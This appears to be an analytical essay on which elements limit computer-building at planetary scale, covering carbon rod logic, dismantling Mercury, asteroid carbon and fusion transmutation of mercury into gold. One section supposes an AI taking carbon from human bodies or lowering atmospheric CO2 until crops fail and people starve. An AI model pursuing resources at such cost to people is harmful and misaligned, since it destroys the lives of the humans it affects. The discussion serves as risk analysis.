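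Silica is the most plentiful of the four and the least stiff. Another weak mineral, apatite, gives some idea of how much slower silica rods might be than diamond ones. Freitas estimates in *Nanomedicine, Volume I* that rods made of apatite, the mineral in bone, would switch about a tenth as fast as diamond rods because they break more easily. If silica rods were also ten times slower, those made from a tonne of rock would still supply roughly 180 times as much computing as diamond rods made from the same amount of rock, provided the builder had the power to run them.

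A mixed design might do better than either. If a lock's bars were silica or sapphire, with only 1,000 carbon atoms left around the joints, the carbon supply would be enough for almost 88 times as many locks. A builder could also use transistors instead. Silicon chips with silica insulation and aluminum wiring are made mostly of the crust's most common elements, plus traces of boron and phosphorus. They would waste far more power than diamond locks, but a carbon shortage would not stop their production.

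### The carbon in people

Yudkowsky's remark that people are made of atoms an AI could use applies to an AI that builds computers from carbon. The average person, counting children, weighs around 50 kg and contains about 12 kg of carbon, enough for about 7 × 10²¹ locks if hydrogen is also available.

The carbon in people's bodies would be a poor reason to attack them, though. Eighteen kilograms of coal contains as much carbon as a person and costs about two dollars. All living people together contain about 0.1 gigatonnes of carbon, which coal mines produce in a little over a week. Even capturing one person's worth of carbon from the air and splitting off the oxygen would use only around 200 kilowatt-hours with present methods, or about $20 of electricity. As with the copper in cities, an AI would probably lose more in a fight than it gained from the material. An agent that wanted every available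 atom might still take the carbon in people after it had used the coal, the ocean and the limestone.

An AI building computers from carbon could kill people much earlier by taking carbon from the air. Most crops grow badly when carbon dioxide falls below about 150 parts per million, and the air now has around 425. Removing about 580 gigatonnes of carbon would bring it down to that level if the ocean and soil released none in response. They would release some, but this would only delay the fall if the AI kept removing carbon. People would then starve even though the AI had no use for the carbon in their bodies.

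## A whole planet as raw material, and making elements by nuclear reactions

A builder who wanted more carbon than Earth can easily supply, or more room to get rid of heat, could build in space. Two well-known proposals involve taking planets apart to surround the Sun with machines, but neither lists the materials those machines would need. The useful share of a planet depends on what the builder wants to make. For Mercury, it ranges from about a thousandth of a percent to nearly two thirds.

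### Two plans for taking planets apart

In 1999 Robert Bradbury proposed the Matrioshka brain, a computer made of several shells around a star, nested like Russian dolls. Each shell would be a dense swarm of separate orbiting machines. The innermost shell would run on the star's light and give off heat, the next would run on that heat, and so on outward. Bradbury assumed mature nanotechnology, which leaves the choice of elements fairly open. The shells would probably need different materials, because the inner ones would be far hotter than the outer ones.

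Eddison, Marsden and colleagues (2017), in *Matrioshka Brain*, calculated that a Matrioshka brain could be 9 × 10¹⁸ times as powerful as the best supercomputer of the time, but would need more resources than are now available. Their figure works out to about 3 billion operations per second for each watt of sunlight. An A100 GPU performs 780 billion per watt, though at lower precision, so the estimate mostly reflects the efficiency of 2017 computers rather than how much computing a star could power.

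The second, more specific plan comes from *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013), which proposes turning Mercury into mirrors that focus sunlight on heat engines or solar cells, to supply energy for launching probes to other galaxies. The paper describes the planet as 30 percent silicate rock and 70 percent metal, mainly iron or iron oxides, and assumes that half of its mass can become reflective surfaces. That half, spread around the Sun at Mercury's distance, comes to 3.92 kg per square meter, the weight of an iron sheet half a millimeter thick.

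The work would start with one square kilometer of solar panels on the surface. Each new batch of collectors would take five years to make and put into orbit, and would then send back power to speed up the mining. Because growth would be exponential, dismantling the planet would take 31 years, and most of it would be removed in the last four.

The mirrors need much less material than this. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest an iron film a thousandth of a millimeter thick, held up by struts. The film alone would take a thousandth of Mercury's mass. Iron reflects light rather poorly, but a very thin coat of aluminum would fix that, and Mercury has more than enough aluminum. A builder could therefore collect all the Sun's light and still have nearly the whole planet left to make into computers.

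### Today's accelerator, made from Mercury

Nobody has sampled Mercury's interior, so the amounts of its rarer elements are largely guesswork. One rough approach is to assume that its metal resembles Earth's core and its rock resembles Earth's mantle. With geochemists' usual estimates for those two, a tonne of Mercury would contain about 617 kg of iron, 132 kg of oxygen, 105 kg of silicon, 68 kg of magnesium, 7 kg of aluminum, 1.4 kg of carbon and 97 grams of copper. The figures for trace elements could easily be several times too high or too low.

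The next table applies the formula N = min(M_i / a_i) to the A100.

| Element | In a tonne of Mercury | In one A100 | Mercury needed per A100 | Earth's upper crust needed per A100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bismuth | 0.022 g | 2.80 g | 129 t | 18 t |
| Tin | 0.39 g | 20.3 g | 52 t | 10 t |
| Copper | 97 g | 1,374 g | 14 t | 49 t |
| Gold | 0.35 g | 0.043 g | 0.12 t | 28 t |
| Palladium | 2.2 g | 0.200 g | 0.09 t | 400 t |

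Palladium is the worst shortage in Earth's crust, but it is not a problem when the whole planet is raw material. Palladium and gold dissolve readily in molten iron, so most of both sank into the core when the Earth formed, and taking the planet apart gives access to the core. Bismuth and tin remain scarce because they evaporate easily, and the inner planets formed with little of either.

Bismuth would run out first, so each tonne of Mercury yields 12 grams of accelerator, about 0.001 percent of the mass. Replacing the bismuth and tin would raise this only to about 0.01 percent, because copper would then run out.

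### A carbon computer and a common one

Carbon computers would do better. If Mercury contains 1.4 kg of carbon per tonne, it could supply about 1.5 kg of diamondoid parts per tonne, or 0.15 percent of its mass. The carbon content might be higher, since NASA's MESSENGER orbiter found signs of graphite in the planet's darkest surface rocks. But the mechanical locks described earlier are also 3 percent hydrogen, so parts like them would need 46 grams of hydrogen per tonne of planet. The ice in Mercury's polar craters contains less than a hundred-thousandth of that amount. Unless the planet's interior holds much more, the builder would run out of hydrogen before carbon and have to import hydrogen.

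The remaining option is to build a machine from Mercury's most abundant elements. It might be 60 percent iron by mass, for frames and radiators, with 15 percent silicon and 15 percent oxygen for chips and insulation, and 10 percent aluminum for wiring. Mercury would then have only enough aluminum to turn 7 percent of the planet's mass into such machines.

Magnesium could replace the aluminum. A magnesium wire is thicker than an aluminum one with the same resistance but only about 7 percent heavier. Magnesium corrodes and burns in air, but this would not matter in a vacuum. The builder could then use about 64 percent of the planet before magnesium ran out. The chips would also need a trace of boron or a similar element to control how the silicon conducts. They would need less than a milligram per tonne of planet, and Mercury probably has around 90 milligrams per tonne.

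| Design | Limiting element | Share of Mercury used | Power needed, compared with the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | Bismuth | 0.001% | 0.0003% |
| Carbon rod logic | Carbon, if hydrogen is available | 0.15% | 770 times |
| Common elements, aluminum wiring | Aluminum | 7% | 1.6% |
| Common elements, magnesium wiring | Magnesium | 64% | 15% |

For the two common-element designs, the last column assumes that they use as much power per kilogram as an A100.

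The usable share differs by a factor of about 50,000 between the first and last rows. With one design, a machine could turn nearly all of a planet into supercomputers, as Minsky imagined, but with another it could use almost none of the planet. Using a larger share of the mass doesn't always provide more compute. By the rough comparison used earlier, the 1.5 kg of rod logic from one tonne of Mercury would match about 50 billion A100s, if there were enough power to run it.

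### When energy and heat run out first

Sandberg had earlier studied the physical limits of very large computers, treating materials, energy and waste heat as separate limits. The limit reached first depends on the machine. A builder making A100s from Mercury would run out of bismuth while using almost none of the Sun's energy. A builder running rod logic at full speed would run out of sunlight after using a little over a thousandth of the planet's carbon. With slower, reversible machines, carbon could become the limit again. All the locks that could be made from Mercury's carbon would use less than 1 percent of the Sun's output if they lost energy only to friction in their joints.

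Waste heat determines how far apart the machines have to be. A closed shell at Mercury's distance from the Sun would settle at about 360°C, too hot for ordinary silicon chips. To radiate all the Sun's energy at room temperature, the shell would need a radius 1.7 times the distance from Earth to the Sun. Two thirds of Mercury spread over that area would come to about a quarter of a kilogram per square meter, which is thin but not absurd. The main drawback is delay, since light would take almost half an hour to cross the structure.

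Heat is a more serious problem while the planet is being dismantled. The blogger thequantummilkman criticizes the plan in *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*. Lifting the whole planet into space takes 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, and Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a tenth of the energy supplied goes into lifting. If most of the work happens in four years, Mercury would have to receive about 1.4 × 10²³ watts. If only 1 percent of this turned into heat at the surface, the surface would have to reach about 4,300 K (4,000°C) to radiate it away, which is above iron's boiling point of about 3,100 K.

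If the builder kept the surface at 1,000 K, shedding the same heat would take about 1,300 years instead of four. Armstrong and Sandberg mention the difficulty of cooling the core. Large radiators, or refining the rock in orbit, would shorten the wait. Heat would therefore greatly delay the work but not change how much the planet can yield.

### Carbon from asteroids and stars

Carbon-rich asteroids are a better place to start than Mercury. The most carbon-rich meteorites are about 3.5 percent carbon, and the sample NASA brought back from the asteroid Bennu has somewhat more. A tonne of such rock would supply material for around 36 kg of carbon computers, compared with 1.5 kg from a tonne of Mercury. The rock also contains plenty of hydrogen, mostly in clay minerals.

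Lifting a kilogram off Mercury takes about 9 megajoules. Even on Ceres, the largest asteroid, it takes only about 0.13 megajoules. But the whole asteroid belt has a mass of about 2.4 × 10²¹ kg, less than a hundredth of Mercury's, and even if all of it were carbon-rich, it would hold less than a fifth of the carbon that Mercury may contain.

Less than 1 percent of the belt could supply all the rod logic that the Sun can power at full speed, so a builder using that design would not need to dismantle a planet. A builder with very efficient machines could use more carbon, and Jupiter has far more. If the whole planet is about 1 percent carbon, like its atmosphere, it holds roughly 40,000 times as much carbon as Mercury.

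Other stars could supply carbon too. Centauri Dreams' *Cloud Computing at Astronomical Scales* (2021) describes a proposal by Laughlin, Adams and colleagues to compute with the carbon-rich material that condenses in the winds of dying stars. The dust forms over thousands of years and the wind carries it outward, so it needs no mining. These stars made much of that carbon by fusing helium. A builder short of some element might hope to make it by nuclear reactions too, on a smaller scale.

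### Why nanotechnology cannot make gold

Mature nanotechnology could not turn one element into another. The number of protons in an atom's nucleus decides which element it is, and gold has 79. Mechanosynthesis, like all chemistry, only rearranges the electrons around the nucleus. Breaking a chemical bond takes a few electronvolts, while knocking a single neutron out of a mercury nucleus takes about 9 million, so the energies used in mechanosynthesis are too low by a factor of about a million.

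In 2000 Robert Freitas considered whether gold coins would keep their value in a world with nanotechnology. Foresight's *What sort of abundance will nanotechnology bring?* quotes his calculation. About one atom in 3 billion in ordinary crustal rock is gold, which comes to 3.1 parts per billion by weight because gold atoms are heavy. Freitas imagined a 10 kg desktop refinery that sorts 10²⁵ atoms a second. It would collect about a millionth of a gram of gold per second, or roughly one ounce a year.

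To do this, the machine would use about a megawatt of power. Freitas says it would also have to process 16,000 tons of rock a year, although the sorting rate implies about 11,000 tonnes. In 2000, the gold was worth $300 and the electricity cost $900,000. At a 2026 gold price of $175,000 per kilogram, the ounce would be worth about $5,400, still less than 1 percent of the cost of the electricity.

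Freitas pointed out that the refinery could break even if a cheaper process first concentrated the gold 3,000-fold. At the 2026 price, about 170-fold would be enough, and natural ores are already more concentrated than that. The calculation therefore has little bearing on gold mining today, but it shows that gold would be expensive once the ores were gone, even with perfect control over atoms. By the estimate used above, rock and metal from Mercury would contain over 100 times as much gold per tonne as the crust, which would bring the refinery close to breaking even.

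### Gold from mercury

Nuclear reactions can change one element into another. Physicists first made gold from mercury with fast neutrons in 1941, but only in tiny amounts. In *Scalable Chrysopoeia via (n, 2n) Reactions Driven by Deuterium-Tritium Fusion Neutrons* (2025), Rutkowski, Harter and Parisi propose making it by the tonne in fusion power plants. All three work for Marathon Fusion, a company that hopes to profit from the idea.

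The plants would fuse deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Each reaction releases 17.6 million electronvolts (MeV), of which a neutron carries away 14.1. If that neutron hits a nucleus of mercury-198, which makes up a tenth of natural mercury, it can knock another neutron loose. This leaves mercury-197, half of which turns into ordinary gold within 64 hours. Fission reactors would make little gold this way, because most of the neutrons from splitting uranium are too slow to knock another neutron out of mercury-198.

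A fusion plant needs a reaction like this anyway. Tritium is so rare that the plant has to make its own by exposing lithium to neutrons. Each fusion uses up one tritium nucleus and produces one neutron, and some neutrons are always lost, so designers add a material that turns one fast neutron into two slower ones. They usually choose beryllium, lead or lithium. Rutkowski and colleagues propose mercury instead, which would make gold a by-product of generating electricity, much as gallium is a by-product of producing aluminum.

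The energy per reaction sets a ceiling on the output. A gigawatt of fusion heat for one year is 3.16 × 10¹⁶ joules, and 17.6 MeV is 2.82 × 10⁻¹² joules, so the plant's yearly number of reactions is

3.16 × 10¹⁶ / (2.82 × 10⁻¹²) = 1.12 × 10²⁸

If each neutron makes one gold atom, that is 18,600 moles of gold, or 3.7 tonnes at 197 grams per mole. A neutron can't normally make a second gold atom, because the two neutrons that leave the mercury nucleus share only about 5 MeV.

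Rutkowski and colleagues simulated a 1.5-gigawatt fusion plant with a layer of mercury and lithium 21 cm thick. In the simulation, the plant produced 2,953 kg of gold a year, or about 2 tonnes per gigawatt, and still made enough tritium. That output implies that 54 percent of the fusion neutrons made gold, which is believable. Producing the gold in practice would require a working power plant and structural materials that can withstand hot mercury and lithium.

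### The shortage moves to mercury

The simulated plant would need 622 tonnes of mercury-198 to start, and would turn less than half a percent of it into gold each year. Rutkowski and colleagues estimate that existing stockpiles and waste could supply 14,000 tonnes of ordinary mercury over ten years. That contains 1,400 tonnes of mercury-198, enough for only two such plants. They suggest that more compact fusion devices might need less than 6 tonnes each, so plant design matters more here than the amount of mercury in the ground.

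Parisi and Azad (2026), in *Self-subsidizing Mercury Remediation with Fusion Reactors*, look for a way to use the other nine tenths of the mercury. A neutron that hits a heavier form of mercury can make it one neutron lighter, and after several hits it becomes mercury-198. This takes far too long in most fusion designs, but could happen within a plant's lifetime if the neutrons were about 100 times as concentrated. Natural mercury needs 3.6 neutrons on average per gold atom, compared with 1.3 for mercury that is already 90 percent mercury-198.

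Parisi and Azad expect neutrons to be scarce at first, which favors purified mercury-198 as the feedstock. If mercury became scarce instead, it would make sense to use all its isotopes. They value the world's 1.5 million tonnes of recoverable mercury at about $174 trillion as a source of gold. That valuation is unrealistic because converting all the mercury would yield several times as much gold as people have ever mined, and the price of gold would collapse.

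After the deposits were used up, transmutation would do little to relieve scarcity. Mercury-198, from which gold can be made, is about as rare in average crustal rock as gold itself, and the planet Mercury probably contains less of the element mercury than gold.

Newly made gold from such a plant would also be slightly radioactive. Rutkowski and colleagues calculate that it would need a radioactive label for about 14 years, and that an ounce would take nearly 18 years to become less radioactive than a banana.

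In a post on October 21, 2026, Marathon Fusion (2026) said it had made stable gold from mercury the month before, "beating CERN's record by a factor of 10." According to EconoTimes' *Marathon Fusion Claims Mercury-to-Gold Test, but Gives No Yield* (2026), the company did not say how much gold it made or what it was comparing. HuffPost Greece reports that CERN's Large Hadron Collider produced about 29 trillionths of a gram of gold between 2015 and 2018. If Marathon Fusion meant ten times that amount, its gold would be worth far less than a cent. The demonstration adds little to the evidence for the power plant, since the reaction itself was never in doubt.

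### Grams of palladium, tonnes of copper

Rutkowski and colleagues point out that the same kind of reaction that makes gold can also turn silver-107 into palladium, the metal that limits how many A100s could be made from Earth's crust. If this worked as well as the gold process, a gigawatt of fusion heat would produce about 1.06 tonnes of palladium a year.

Ten million A100s contain 2 tonnes of palladium and draw 4 gigawatts. A fusion plant that turned 40 percent of its heat into electricity would need to produce 10 gigawatts of heat to run them, and could make all their palladium from silver in about ten weeks. The builder would first have to remove silver's other natural isotope, which would otherwise turn into radioactive waste with a half-life of 418 years. The process would add silver to the list of required materials, but silver is about 100 times as common as palladium in the crust.

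Replacing copper with aluminum would be far easier than making copper with fusion neutrons. Even if every neutron produced one copper atom, a gigawatt-year of fusion heat would yield at most 1.2 tonnes. Making the 1.4 kg in a single A100 would release as much energy as the A100 uses in about 2,900 years. Making the 39 million tonnes in a terawatt of data centers would release around 33 million gigawatt-years of heat, as much energy as the world now uses in 1,700 years.

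The same problem rules out turning Mercury's iron into carbon. Iron nuclei are among the most tightly bound, so converting them to carbon would take at least 100 trillion joules per kilogram, even with a perfectly efficient machine, which nobody knows how to build. Lifting a kilogram of carbon out of Jupiter's gravity takes about 1.8 billion joules, some 60,000 times less.
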